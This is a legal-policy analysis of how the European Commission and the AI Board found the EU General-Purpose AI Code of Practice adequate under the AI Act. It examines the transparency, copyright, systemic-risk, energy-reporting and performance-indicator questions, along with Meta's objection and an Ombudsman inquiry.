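# How the EU judged its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice adequate

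## What was assessed, by whom and under which law?

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) is a voluntary document that companies can follow to show that they meet the European Union's rules for large, versatile AI models. On 1 August 2025, the European Commission (the EU's executive) and the European Artificial Intelligence Board (the Board) each found that the Code adequately covers the duties in those rules. The Board has one representative from each Member State. The duties began to apply on 2 August.

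The rules form Chapter V of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Most of the Act deals with AI systems, roughly the finished products that people use. It bans a few practices and sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems. Chapter V deals with the models on which companies build AI systems, and the finding of 1 August concerns only that chapter.

### Models, providers and systemic risk

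The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different systems or applications. The large language models behind chat assistants are the obvious example. The definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before a market launch. It contains no numerical threshold, but the Commission's guidelines include one of more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) in training, according to Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025), a law firm's briefing for clients.

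The duties fall on the provider, which is the company or other body that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark, whether or not it charges for it. A company that further trains another firm's model can also become a provider in some circumstances, though Latham & Watkins notes that its duties then cover only its own modifications.

Some providers have extra duties because their models present systemic risk. The Act limits this term to risks specific to "high-impact capabilities", which it defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models, so the threshold rises as the best models improve. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the model reaches so many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental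 rights or society as a whole. Finally, the risk must be able to spread at scale through the products that other companies build on the model. Latham & Watkins wrote that only a few very powerful models met the criteria at the time.

### The two sets of duties

Every provider of a general-purpose model has four main duties, which the European Commission's *Article 53* page gives in full:

- Article 53(1)(a): write technical documentation of the model, including its training, testing and evaluation results, keep it current, and supply it to the authorities on request.
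- Article 53(1)(b): give companies that want to build the model into their own systems enough information to understand its capabilities and limits and to meet their own duties under the Act.
- Article 53(1)(c): put in place a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for detecting and respecting the opt-outs by which rights holders reserve their works from text and data mining.
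- Article 53(1)(d): publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the model's training content, on a template that the AI Office provides.

The AI Office, which appears throughout Chapter V, is the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence, with its weights and architecture public, are exempt from the duties in (a) and (b) unless the model presents systemic risk. The duties in (c) and (d) still apply to them. Latham & Watkins' remark that open-source models are "generally exempt" from the Code is too broad, because their providers still need a copyright policy, which is the subject of one of the Code's chapters.

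Providers of models with systemic risk have four further duties. The wording is in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the Act:

- Article 55(1)(a): evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art protocols and tools, and carry out and document adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour.
- Article 55(1)(b): assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, including their sources, whether they stem from the model's development, its release or its use.
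- Article 55(1)(c): track and document serious incidents and possible corrective measures, and report them without undue delay to the AI Office and, as appropriate, to national authorities.
- Article 55(1)(d): ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

A code can help a provider prove compliance with only these eight items. Chapter V also obliges providers to cooperate with the authorities (Article 53(3)) and obliges those outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it (Article 54). But Articles 53(4) and 55(2) let a provider rely on a code only for the duties in Articles 53(1) and 55(1), and Article 54 has no such clause.

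### Why the Act uses a code

Article 55 does not specify how many evaluations to run or what level of cybersecurity counts as "adequate", so somebody has to fill in these details.

EU product law usually does this through harmonised standards. The Commission asks the European standardisation organisations to turn a legal requirement into a technical specification. Once a reference to the standard appears in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows the standard has a presumption of conformity. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards explains that this shifts the burden of proof to the authorities, who must show that the company does not comply. The *Article 40* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu shows that the Act offers this presumption for general-purpose models as well as high-risk systems.

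No harmonised standard exists for general-purpose models, and those now in preparation deal with high-risk systems. The first of these were not due until about five years after the two main standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, set up their joint AI committee, though part of that time passed before the Act became law. The lack of a standard for general-purpose models is also partly the Commission's choice. MLex's *EU's wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* reported that the Commission was holding back the launch of standards for these models to test the Code first.

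Under the Act, providers may therefore rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance "until a harmonised standard is published". A code was quicker to produce than a standard, but it is weaker because the presumption of conformity is, according to the European Commission, "unique to harmonised standards". While no standard exists, a provider that does not use the Code has to persuade the Commission that its own "alternative adequate means" are good enough, which partly explains why the preamble to the Act describes codes as a "central tool" for compliance.

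### How the Code is built

Thirteen independent experts, not the Commission, wrote the Code. They chaired or vice-chaired working groups and took input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, including model providers, academics, rights holders and civil society organisations. The Commission therefore announced on 10 July 2025 that it had "received" the final version (*General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, 2025). The AI Office still had a large part in the process, because Article 56(1) requires it to encourage and facilitate the drawing up of codes, and so it helped with a text that it would later have to assess.

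The Code has three chapters, written by separate authors, and twelve commitments in all. Each commitment is a main promise, and its measures are the specific steps a signatory takes to keep it.

| Chapter | Commitments | Addressed to | Duties concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 1 | All providers | Article 53(1)(a) and (b) |
| Copyright | 1 | All providers | Article 53(1)(c) |
| Safety and Security | 10 | Providers of models with systemic risk | Article 55(1)(a) to (d) |

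The Code has no chapter on Article 53(1)(d), which requires a public summary of training content, because the AI Office issued the template for that summary separately.

Under the Transparency chapter, a provider mainly fills in a Model Documentation Form with details including the model's technical properties, training, energy consumption and intended use. The form marks which entries are for the AI Office, which for national authorities and which for companies building on the model. Under the Copyright chapter, signatories adopt a copyright policy and accept limits on how their web crawlers (programs that collect pages automatically) gather training material. They also promise safeguards against infringing outputs and a contact point for complaints.

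The ten commitments on safety and security make up by far the largest part of the Code and concern the fewest companies. They describe a risk management process. According to Latham & Watkins, a signatory adopts a written framework, identifies the systemic risks of its model, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. It puts safety mitigations in place and secures the model and its infrastructure. It also sends the AI Office a report on the model before release, assigns responsibility for the risks within the company, reports serious incidents and keeps records of the process.

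In practice, a provider can sign one chapter without the others. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists xAI as having signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and adds that the company must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties.

### The task in Article 56(6)

The legal basis for the August finding is the original version of Article 56(6), which had two subparagraphs. A 2026 amendment has since rewritten the provision, but *Article 56 Codes of Practice*, an online copy from the law firm Mishcon de Reya, preserves the original text.

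The first required the AI Office and the Board to regularly monitor and evaluate whether participants were achieving a code's objectives, to assess whether a code covers the obligations in Articles 53 and 55, and to publish "their assessment of the adequacy" of the codes. On 1 August the two bodies published the results of the second task, for which they had compared the code's text with those obligations. They did not examine whether OpenAI, Google or any other company was meeting the obligations, which did not yet apply.

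The second subparagraph gave the Commission a separate and optional power. It could approve a code by implementing act and so give it "general validity within the Union". An implementing act is a binding measure, and for this one the Commission would have had to use the examination procedure, in which a committee of Member State representatives votes on the draft. Some commentary ran the two subparagraphs together. Latham & Watkins, for instance, wrote that the Code has general validity "through its endorsement" on 1 August. That cannot be right on the wording, because only an implementing act could confer general validity and the Commission's finding took the form of an opinion. (Whether the finding still made the Code an "approved" one, a word that Articles 53 and 55 use without defining, is a harder question about its legal effect.)

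Article 56(9) required codes to be ready by 2 May 2025, a deadline the Code missed by more than two months. The same provision allowed the Commission to write common rules for providers itself, again by implementing act, if no code could be finalised by 2 August 2025 or if the AI Office judged the code inadequate. Those rules would have been binding, unlike the Code, which is voluntary.

### Was the Commission the right assessor?

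Article 56(6) assigned the assessment of the Code to the AI Office and the Board, but the document of 1 August is a Commission Opinion, C(2025) 5361. CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance*, a summary from a digital-policy project, also attributes to the Commission the finding that the Code "adequately covers" the duties. In July 2025, the law firm DLA Piper had read Article 56(6) to mean that the assessment was not the Commission's task. If that reading were correct, the Commission would have had no power to give the Opinion, and the AI Office would still have to make an assessment.

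The reading has some support. The original paragraph named the AI Office for the assessment and the Commission for the implementing act, and lawyers ordinarily presume that different terms in a law mean different things. Article 56(9) makes the same distinction in a single sentence, where the AI Office "deems" a code inadequate and the Commission then makes rules.

But under Article 3(47) of the Act, references to the AI Office "shall be construed as references to the Commission", with no exception for Article 56. The same definition describes the Office as the Commission's "function" of contributing to the implementation and supervision of the rules on AI. The Office is not an agency with its own legal existence, which is consistent with artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 64* page, where the Commission is to develop the EU's expertise in AI "through the AI Office".

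Article 56 still makes sense if "Commission" replaces "AI Office", which supports the definition. Under Article 56(6), the Commission and the Board would assess a code, and the Commission could then approve it by implementing act. Under Article 56(9), the Commission would both find a code inadequate and make the common rules that follow. The two subparagraphs of Article 56(6) would still differ in procedure, because the Commission needs the Member States' committee for an implementing act but not for an assessment. The drafters probably wrote "AI Office" where they expected its staff to do the work. That choice concerns the Commission's internal organisation and does not reduce its powers.

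DLA Piper's reading therefore fails as an objection to the Opinion. The Commission was legally the first assessor, whichever of its officials made the comparison. The Board was also an assessor, and no definition merges it with the Commission, so under the original text an assessment by the Commission alone would have been incomplete. The amended paragraph, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 56* page prints beside the old one, now names the Commission directly. The amendment changed the Board's role but only relabelled the first assessor.

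## What test did the Commission apply?

In its Opinion of 1 August 2025, the Commission compared the Code first with the duties in Articles 53 and 55, and then with the aims that Article 56 sets for any code of practice, such as clear objectives and regular reporting by signatories. It concluded that the Code meets the adequacy requirements of Article 56(6) and contributes to the proper application of the Act, according to the entry *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* in Digital Policy Alert's database of digital regulation.

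The original Article 56(6) provides a clear basis only for the comparison with the duties, and does not mention the aims. The Commission probably took the comparison with the aims from the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Article 45(4) of that law expressly requires an assessment of whether codes of conduct "meet the aims specified" in two earlier paragraphs, and the Commission gave an opinion on that basis in January 2025.

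A missed duty would therefore be more serious than a missed aim. If the Code had no commitment on cybersecurity, it would fail the one requirement that Article 56(6) states plainly. The aims are less strict, because paragraphs 2, 4 and 5 of Article 56 set out only what the AI Office (with the Board, in paragraphs 2 and 4) "shall aim to ensure". This obliges the Office, not the experts who wrote the Code, to try. So a code could presumably miss an aim and still be adequate. Because the Office is part of the Commission, the Commission was also partly assessing its own work when it checked the aims.

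For the duties, the Commission matched each one to the corresponding part of the Code. Digital Policy Alert reports that the Commission linked the Code's commitments to Annex XI, the Act's list of what technical documentation must contain, and to the duties on serious incidents and cybersecurity in Article 55(1)(c) and (d). CADE adds that the Commission saw the Model Documentation Form and the appendices on types of risk and mitigation as practical tools that counted in the Code's favour.

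### The aims in Article 56

Article 56(2) lists four subjects that a code should cover. The corresponding commitments are in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, an online edition of the Code.

| Subject in Article 56(2) | Where the Code deals with it |
|---|---|
| (a) Keeping the information for authorities and downstream companies up to date | Transparency chapter, Commitment 1 |
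| (b) The level of detail in the summary of training content | Not in the Code; the AI Office issued a separate template |
| (c) The type and nature of systemic risks and, where appropriate, their sources | Safety and Security chapter, Commitment 2 and an appendix |
| (d) Assessing, managing and documenting those risks, in proportion to them | Safety and Security chapter, mainly Commitments 1 and 3 to 10 |

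Point (d) is the most demanding because it requires the measures to take account of a risk's severity and probability. The Code does this in places. For example, it exempts a model from the security commitment if the model is less capable than at least one model whose parameters anyone can download. A thief would gain little by stealing such a model, so expensive protection would be out of proportion to the risk.

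Article 56(4) concerns clear objectives, and CADE reports that the Commission found the Code's objectives clear. They are clear, but modest. The overarching objective largely restates the purpose of the Act. The two specific objectives are to serve as a guide for demonstrating compliance with Articles 53 and 55, and to ensure that providers comply while enabling the AI Office to check those that rely on the Code. Neither includes a target for reducing any particular risk, so it would be hard to tell from the objectives alone whether the Code had succeeded.

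Under the same paragraph, the AI Office and the Board should also aim for codes that take "due account" of everyone with a stake, including people the models affect. The case that the Code does this rests mostly on how it was developed. Werner (2025), in *EU Commission Confirms General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as Adequate Tool*, a news report on the Opinion, lists industry leaders, civil society, academia and Member State representatives among those involved. Rights holders also took part. Piracy Monitor's *EU's AI Code of Practice obligations seem to favor platform providers* carries a statement in which they "strongly reject any claim" that the Code strikes a fair and workable balance.

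Their dissatisfaction does not show that the Code misses the aim, since drafters can take due account of an interest and still decide against it. Nor does a wide consultation show that the Code meets the aim, because Article 56(4) is about what codes contain and a consultation shows only that the drafters heard people. Better evidence would be a measure that serves somebody other than the provider or the regulator, such as the contact point for complaints in the Copyright chapter.

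Under Article 56(5), the AI Office should aim to ensure that signatories report to it regularly on how they are implementing their commitments and on the outcomes. The Code largely provides for this on systemic risk. Signatories notify the AI Office of their safety framework, send it a report on each model before release, keep that report up to date and report serious incidents. Small and medium-sized firms and small mid-caps (somewhat larger companies) may put less detail in their model reports, which fits the article's requirement that reporting reflect differences in size and capacity.

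The other two chapters require much less reporting. Under the Transparency chapter, the AI Office receives information only when it requests it, and the Copyright commitment includes no regular report to the Office. According to CADE, the Commission considered the reporting commitments, "especially for systemic risk", adequate for current implementation. That qualification matters because a provider whose model presents no systemic risk can follow the Code fully without ever sending the AI Office a regular report. For such providers, it is hard to see how the Code achieves the aim in Article 56(5).

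### The missing key performance indicators

The final Code contains no key performance indicators, which are metrics for judging whether an objective is being met, such as the share of incident reports that reach a regulator on time. Article 56(4) provides for commitments or measures "including key performance indicators as appropriate", and Article 56(5) provides for reports on outcomes "as measured against" those indicators, again "as appropriate".

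The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from December 2024, contained indicators of results. The drafters described them as preliminary, with some quantitative and others "more qualitative". The indicators accompanied each measure, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's commentary, *Copyright and the third draft of the EU GPAI Code*. In the third draft, from March 2025, the drafters moved some indicators into the measures themselves and dropped the rest. A news summary from the legal publisher LexisNexis described that draft as a shift from prescriptive rules to results, with more freedom for providers in how they achieve the Code's safety aims. It is a little odd that a draft more focused on results removed the separate indicators for them.

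In the Opinion, the Commission acknowledged the gap. According to CADE and Werner, it said that the reporting commitments are enough for now and that future versions should explore performance metrics and expand reporting. It reportedly thought indicators were not yet appropriate.

On the whole, the words "as appropriate" support that reading. The Act uses the same phrase in Article 55(1)(c), under which providers report serious incidents to the AI Office "and, as appropriate," to national authorities. There it plainly allows for cases in which no national authority receives a report. Article 45(3) of the Digital Services Act, which closely resembles Article 56(4) and (5) of the AI Act, provides for codes that "contain key performance indicators", with no qualifier. The legislators who wrote the AI Act added one, and the natural explanation is that they wanted to leave room for a code without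 indicators.

The last sentence of Article 56(5) gives some support to the stricter reading, that "as appropriate" determines which indicators a code contains and how many, but not whether it contains any. The sentence requires key performance indicators to reflect the size and capacity of participants, which suggests that a code would normally have some. But it makes equally good sense as a rule for whatever indicators a code has.

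The wording therefore permits the omission of indicators if there is a good reason, and the reason is better for some measures than for others. Bitkom's *EU Anforderungen KI Anbieter*, a statement from Germany's digital industry association, notes that there are often hardly any established methods for identifying and assessing risks to fundamental rights and society. A numerical indicator for that work could easily reward the wrong thing. But punctuality is easy to measure. The Code already sets deadlines for incident reports, so the AI Office would only have to count how many arrive on time. Complaints to the copyright contact point would be nearly as easy to count. The Commission had a fair case for leaving out indicators on risk assessment, but a much weaker one for accepting a code with no indicators.

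Reporting cannot simply replace indicators either, since the two work together under Article 56(5). Without a common measure, each company decides what counts as a good outcome, and the AI Office will find it hard to compare companies' reports. The question will come up again when the Code is revised, because the 2026 amendment left the wording on indicators in Article 56(5) unchanged (artificialintelligenceact.eu).

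### Four things that "adequate" could mean

The Act does not define "adequate". Somebody who hears that the Commission found the Code adequate could take that as an answer to any of four questions:

- Is there something in the Code for every duty?
- Would a provider that does everything in the Code comply with the Act?
- Would the Code reduce risk in practice?
- Does a signatory have to do more than the Act requires?

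The answers can differ. Suppose the Code's entire measure on incidents were "Signatories will report serious incidents to the AI Office". That measure would set no deadline, but Article 55(1)(c) requires providers to report "without undue delay".

An assessor who only checked that the Code had something on every duty might accept this measure, because it covers the right subject and names the right authority. A stricter assessor would treat timing as part of the duty and mark the timing as missing.

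Suppose a model shuts down a hospital's records system and the provider tells the AI Office seven months later. The provider has followed the measure but has almost certainly broken the Act. The drafters could close this gap by copying the words "without undue delay" into the measure. A provider that followed it would then comply with the Act by definition, but would learn nothing about when to report that isn't already in the Act.

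Judging whether the measure would reduce risk requires a record of real incidents, not just the measure's wording. An early report might let the AI Office warn other companies that use the same model, and a report after seven months probably would not. But even an early report would help only if someone acted on it.

The measure clearly demands less than the Act. It could demand more if the drafters added a short, fixed deadline, as they did in the real Code. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) gives two examples. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption to critical infrastructure, counted from when they become aware of a disruption that their model caused or may reasonably have caused. They have 15 days from learning of the model's involvement to report serious harm to health, violations of fundamental rights, and serious damage to property or the environment. Article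 55 sets neither deadline. A provider that took three days to report an infrastructure failure would break its commitment under the Code, but might still persuade a court that the delay was not "undue".

Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force and Final GPAI Code* lists the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions that the Code leaves open. A company may therefore know that its deadline is two days and still be unsure whether it must report the event.

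In the Opinion, the Commission squarely answered whether there is something in the Code for every duty. It found that there is.

The Commission judged that the Code's measures are in general good enough to show compliance with the Act, but it did not promise that every provider that follows them will comply. Its finding that the Code "adequately covers" the duties must mean more than that the right headings are present, since otherwise even the invented measure would pass. But the Code's own objectives include a warning that adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance". CADE also reports the Commission's caution that participation does not replace broader obligations under EU law, particularly on copyright.

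The Commission did not establish that the Code would reduce risk. It could not have done so on 1 August, because the duties did not yet apply and there were no results to examine. The Code's design also makes its effect on risk hard to predict. Under Commitment 4 of the Safety and Security chapter, signatories specify their own criteria for acceptable systemic risk, so two companies could both follow the Code and accept quite different levels of risk.

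The Commission did not need to decide whether signatories must do more than the Act requires, since a code with twice as many demands as the Act would still cover the Act's duties. CADE reports a finding that the Code aligns with the legal framework, but a finding that general leaves room to dispute particular measures.

### Meta's objection

Meta, which develops the Llama models, refused to sign the Code in July 2025. It complained of legal uncertainties, according to the Swiss legal site datenrecht.ch, and argued that the Code goes beyond the Act.

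Others in the industry had similar worries. In the spring, *How to Finalise the GPAI Code*, published by the technology industry policy site Disruptive Competition Project, warned that "regulatory overreach" would put signatories at a disadvantage. It was discussing the third draft, which still had a round of revision to come. Bitkom argued that the final text creates new legal uncertainty by requiring providers of the most capable models to search continuously for conceivable risks, not only those on a list.

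The official reply is that the Code helps providers meet their existing obligations "without creating new ones, extending existing ones, or imposing additional burdens", as quoted in *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*, a briefing by the law firm Paul, Weiss. This is legally correct, because the Code is voluntary and a company that refuses to sign it has the same duties as before. But Meta's complaint is about what signatories promise to do, and a voluntary promise can go further than the law requires.

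The only way to settle that is to ask of each measure whether a provider that skipped it could still satisfy the Act. Bitkom's example does not strongly support Meta. Article 55(1)(b) requires providers to assess "possible" systemic risks, including their sources, and a provider that checked only a fixed list of known dangers would struggle to show that it had done so. The open-ended search is burdensome but a fair interpretation of the duty. The two-day deadline is less clear, because a three-day delay might sometimes be lawful.

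Meta's case is better on two other commitments in the Safety and Security chapter. Signatories promise to promote a "healthy risk culture" and to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports where necessary. Article 55(1) mentions neither. Culture may well affect how carefully a company manages risk, so a defender of the Code could treat it as part of mitigation. Publication is harder to defend as mitigation, because a provider could assess and mitigate its risks thoroughly while reporting only to the AI Office. Still, the publication commitment goes only slightly beyond the Article. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, signatories need to publish the summaries only where that helps to reduce risks, and a model that qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" is exempt.

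Where Meta is right that a measure goes beyond the Act, a company has a reason not to sign the Code, but the measure does not make the Code inadequate. Under Article 56(2), codes should cover "at least" the obligations in Articles 53 and 55, so the legislators expected that a code might contain more. The paragraph also requires measures on systemic risk to be proportionate to the risks, but a measure can go beyond the Act and still be proportionate.

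Providers that refuse to sign the Code give up some benefits. Andrews reports in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that the Commission promised companies following the Code a "reduced administrative burden" and more legal certainty than those that show compliance in other ways. A provider may therefore accept a few commitments that the Act does not require in order to get these benefits. Meta refused, so it has to show by other means that it complies with the Act, but it need not meet the Code's two-day reporting deadline if it can show that a later report was still "without undue delay".

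## Does the Code cover the duties of all providers under Article 53?

The Code covers the first three duties in Article 53(1) fairly well, with some gaps, but not the fourth. The Commission still found it adequate for Article 53 as a whole. The last column below gives the Commission's finding as Digital Policy Alert and CADE report it.

| Duty | Where the Code deals with it | The Commission's finding |
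|---|---|---|
| Article 53(1)(a): technical documentation | Transparency chapter and its Model Documentation Form | Adequate; the Code addresses the documentation duties in Annex XI |
| Article 53(1)(b): information for companies building on the model | The same chapter and form | Adequate; the form is a practical tool for compliance |
| Article 53(1)(c): copyright policy | Copyright chapter, five measures | Adequate, but signing does not replace duties under copyright law |
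| Article 53(1)(d): public summary of training content | Nowhere; the AI Office issued a separate template | Included in the general finding on Article 53 |

### Documentation for authorities and for other companies

Two annexes to the Act specify the information that providers must record. Annex XI lists what the AI Office and national authorities can request, and Annex XII lists what providers must make available to downstream companies (those that intend to build the model into their own AI systems). The lists overlap, but the authorities are entitled to considerably more information.

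| Information | Authorities (Annex XI) | Downstream companies (Annex XII) |
|---|---|---|
| Intended tasks, acceptable use policy, licence | Yes | Yes |
| Architecture and number of parameters | Yes | Yes |
| Type and origin of the training data, and how the provider cleaned and filtered it | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum size of inputs and outputs | No | Yes |
| Training methods and the reasons for key design choices | Yes | No |
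| Computing power used and training time | Yes | No |
| Energy consumption | Yes | No |

A firm that builds a customer-service tool needs to know how much text the model can take in at once, but not how long its training lasted. The Model Documentation Form combines the two lists and marks who should receive each item, so providers don't have to work that out themselves.

National authorities must request information through the AI Office, which then asks the provider for it, as Gil Gasiola explains in *The GPAI Code of Practice* (2025). Each request must state its legal basis and purpose and cover only information strictly necessary for the authority's tasks. A signatory must give downstream companies the entries marked for them without requiring such a justification, though it can still protect its trade secrets.

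The Act requires providers to keep the documentation "up-to-date", and the Code's Transparency chapter is more specific about how. Signatories revise the documentation when relevant information changes, including when they update the model, and keep earlier versions for ten years after the model goes on the market. The ten-year period probably comes from Article 54, which sets the same period for the EU representatives of foreign providers. A downstream company can also request further information that it needs to understand the model or comply with the Act, and the signatory normally has 14 days to answer.

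The form is weaker on testing. Article 53(1)(a) requires documentation of the model's "training and testing process and the results of its evaluation", but the form has entries for the data used in testing and none for the results.

Article 53 itself requires every provider to document its model's evaluation results, and Annex XI lists only what the documentation must contain "at a minimum". A provider of a model without systemic risk could therefore complete every entry in the form and still have incomplete documentation. It can fix this by attaching its test results, though the form has no entry for them. The omission is partly defensible, because the first section of Annex XI, which applies to every provider, does not list evaluation results either. Only the second section does, and it applies only to models with systemic risk, whose providers report their evaluations under the Safety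 and Security chapter. Digital Policy Alert notes that the Commission took both sections into account.

### Energy consumption

The dispute over energy data concerns one entry in the form. Annex XI requires the "known or estimated energy consumption of the model". If the figure is unknown, the provider may estimate it from the computational resources used, according to the *Energy and resource efficiency* page of the Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's network regulator.

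The form has entries for the energy used in training, in megawatt-hours, and for how it was measured or estimated. A signatory may leave out the figure if it cannot make an estimate because a supplier of computing power or hardware has not provided critical information, but it should then say what kind of information it lacks. Annex XI contains no such exemption.

It is hard to see when a provider would need it. Suppose a company knows that training took 10^25 floating-point operations and that its rented chips each averaged 4 × 10^14 operations a second. Training then took 2.5 × 10^10 chip-seconds, or about 6.9 million chip-hours. If each chip and its share of the cooling drew one kilowatt, training used about 6,900 megawatt-hours.

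If the cloud company won't disclose the real power draw, the provider can estimate it from the chip maker's published figure and a typical allowance for cooling. The result might be wrong by a third, but Annex XI accepts estimates. Annex XI also requires the provider to document the computing resources it used for training, so the provider should always have the starting figure for the calculation.

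The exemption is therefore harmless if the AI Office interprets "critical information" strictly, since hardly any provider could then use it. If the Office interprets the term leniently, a signatory could follow the Code and still break the Act.

On 29 July 2025, Sergey Lagodinsky, a Member of the European Parliament who had followed the Act through the legislative process, called the exemption a loophole that violates the Act and urged the Commission to fix it in the adequacy assessment (Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU lawmaker slams AI Act's code of practice over energy consumption 'loophole'*). The Commission found the Code adequate three days later. In October, Lagodinsky complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in the EU institutions, arguing that the exemption makes the duty unenforceable (Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act's energy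 disclosure application*).

The Commission had told him that it could only decide whether the Code as a whole was adequate, and could not amend it to match the Act. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 19 February 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies between guidelines on AI Act*). She asked the Commission to answer the specific concerns about energy and to clarify its position that it had no power to assess individual elements of the Code (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*).

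The Commission was right that it could not rewrite the text, since Article 56(6) let it assess codes but not amend them. But an assessor can hardly decide whether a code covers a list of obligations without looking at its individual elements. The Commission did this when it matched particular commitments to particular duties, and it criticised the Code's lack of performance indicators while still finding the whole adequate. It could have added a sentence to the Opinion saying that the exemption does not release anyone from Annex XI.

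Anjinho closed the inquiry on 8 October 2026 and encouraged the Commission to fulfil the Act's objectives on energy data (the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data* (2026)). The wording suggests she thought there was still work to do, more than a year after the Opinion. The Ombudsman's decisions do not bind the Commission, and she cannot annul the Opinion or change the form.

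The Commission can act without changing the Code. Article 53(5) allows it to set binding methods for measuring and calculating energy consumption, which would apply to both signatories and non-signatories. Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement* describes a 2026 consultation in which the Commission asked developers and their suppliers how accessible the necessary data are and which indicators would be suitable, with the aim of creating a practical measurement framework. If a method specified default values for missing data, providers would have little excuse for leaving an entry blank.

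A model also uses electricity after training, each time it answers a question (inference). The form has an entry for the amount of computation inference needs for a benchmark task, but none for energy. Whether that is enough depends on whether the energy consumption "of the model" in Annex XI covers training alone or inference as well.

The history of the Act favours the narrower meaning. *AI, Climate, and Regulation* (2024) describes how negotiators weakened the Act's environmental provisions, particularly on inference, after the European Parliament proposed stronger ones in June 2023. The European Environment Agency, quoted by the energy-industry outlet Enlit, also considers that current rules focus on training and only partly regulate the energy used for inference. On that reading, the form satisfies the Act on inference and collects slightly more information than the Act requires.

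Closing the loophole would not make the energy figures public either, because those entries are for the AI Office and the national authorities. Annex XII does not mention energy, so it gives downstream companies no right to the figures. The Code only encourages signatories to consider publishing their documentation, so a researcher comparing the energy use of two commercial models would still depend on what the providers choose to publish.

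### The copyright policy

Article 53(1)(c) refers to an exception in the EU's 2019 copyright directive. The exception lets anyone copy works for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material, if they have lawful access to the works and the rights holder has not expressly reserved that use. Providers must have a policy to identify such reservations, "including through state-of-the-art technologies".

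The European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2025), counts five measures in the Copyright chapter. The first requires a signatory to set out its copyright policy in a single document, keep it up to date, put it into practice and assign responsibility for it within the company. Publishing a summary is optional, so rights holders may never see the policy.

The second measure, on lawful access, bars a signatory's crawlers from getting around paywalls or other technical protections. They must also avoid websites that courts or public authorities in the EU or the European Economic Area have recognised as persistent commercial-scale infringers. Gil Gasiola notes that EU authorities will maintain a dynamic list of these sites. The measure is easy to check, but it has no effect on a pirate site until a court or public authority has acted against it.

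The third measure, on opt-outs, requires signatories to follow robots.txt, a file in which a website's operator tells crawlers which pages to leave alone. This works well for a newspaper that runs its own site, but much less well for a photographer whose pictures appear on other people's sites, because only the operators of those sites can edit the file.

The measure therefore extends to other machine-readable signals, such as a notice embedded in the image. But signatories must respect such a signal only if a standards body has adopted it, or if it is technically workable, widely used by rights holders and generally agreed. The measure does not protect a photographer who uses a less common format, although the chapter leaves open the possibility that the reservation is legally valid.

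Under the fourth measure, signatories use technical safeguards to stop their models from reproducing protected training content in an infringing way, and forbid infringing uses in their terms. Under the fifth, they provide the contact point and a complaints procedure, and must handle complaints diligently and within a reasonable time. Article 53(1)(c) mentions neither outputs nor complaints, but a policy for complying with copyright law as a whole could reasonably cover both.

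The chapter has no measure on ready-made datasets from third parties, although many training datasets are of this kind. Its rules on access and opt-outs apply when a signatory crawls the web or has another company crawl it on its behalf. The third draft would have had signatories seek information about the protected content in third-party datasets, but the drafters removed that measure from the final version.

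Article 53(1)(c) applies no matter who ran the crawler. A provider that downloads a collection of articles someone else gathered by ignoring robots.txt still needs a policy for identifying the rights reservations expressed there. The Code's general commitment to have a copyright policy arguably extends to this case, but it does not tell the provider what to do. The Code therefore covers little of this duty for a company that trains mostly on other people's datasets.

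#### What the Commission left to copyright law

The Commission judged whether the chapter is a good way to meet a duty in the AI Act, not whether training a model on protected works is lawful. The Commission's caution about copyright law and a similar one in the chapter leave that second question open. National courts, and ultimately the EU's Court of Justice, decide how to interpret copyright law.

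Suppose the photographer writes "no use for AI training" under each picture, and a signatory's crawler copies the pictures because robots.txt permits it. The AI Office might be satisfied that the signatory has an adequate policy and follows it. The photographer could still sue, and a court would have to decide whether a reservation in ordinary language is valid. If the court found that it was, the signatory would be liable for infringement, and neither the Code nor the Opinion would be a defence.

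The separation follows from the wording of the Act, which requires providers to have a policy for complying with copyright law but does not change that law. The preamble adds that the AI Office should monitor whether providers have met these duties without assessing the training data work by work. Because of this separation, the finding does not settle whether a provider's training was lawful, which limits its value to both providers and rights holders.

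#### The rights holders' objections

At the end of July 2025, a broad coalition of organisations from the cultural and creative industries published a joint statement rejecting any claim that the Code struck a fair and workable balance. The coalition said that its members had participated in detail throughout the drafting, but that the final text did not address their core concerns. It judged that neither the Code nor the training-content template meaningfully implemented the Act.

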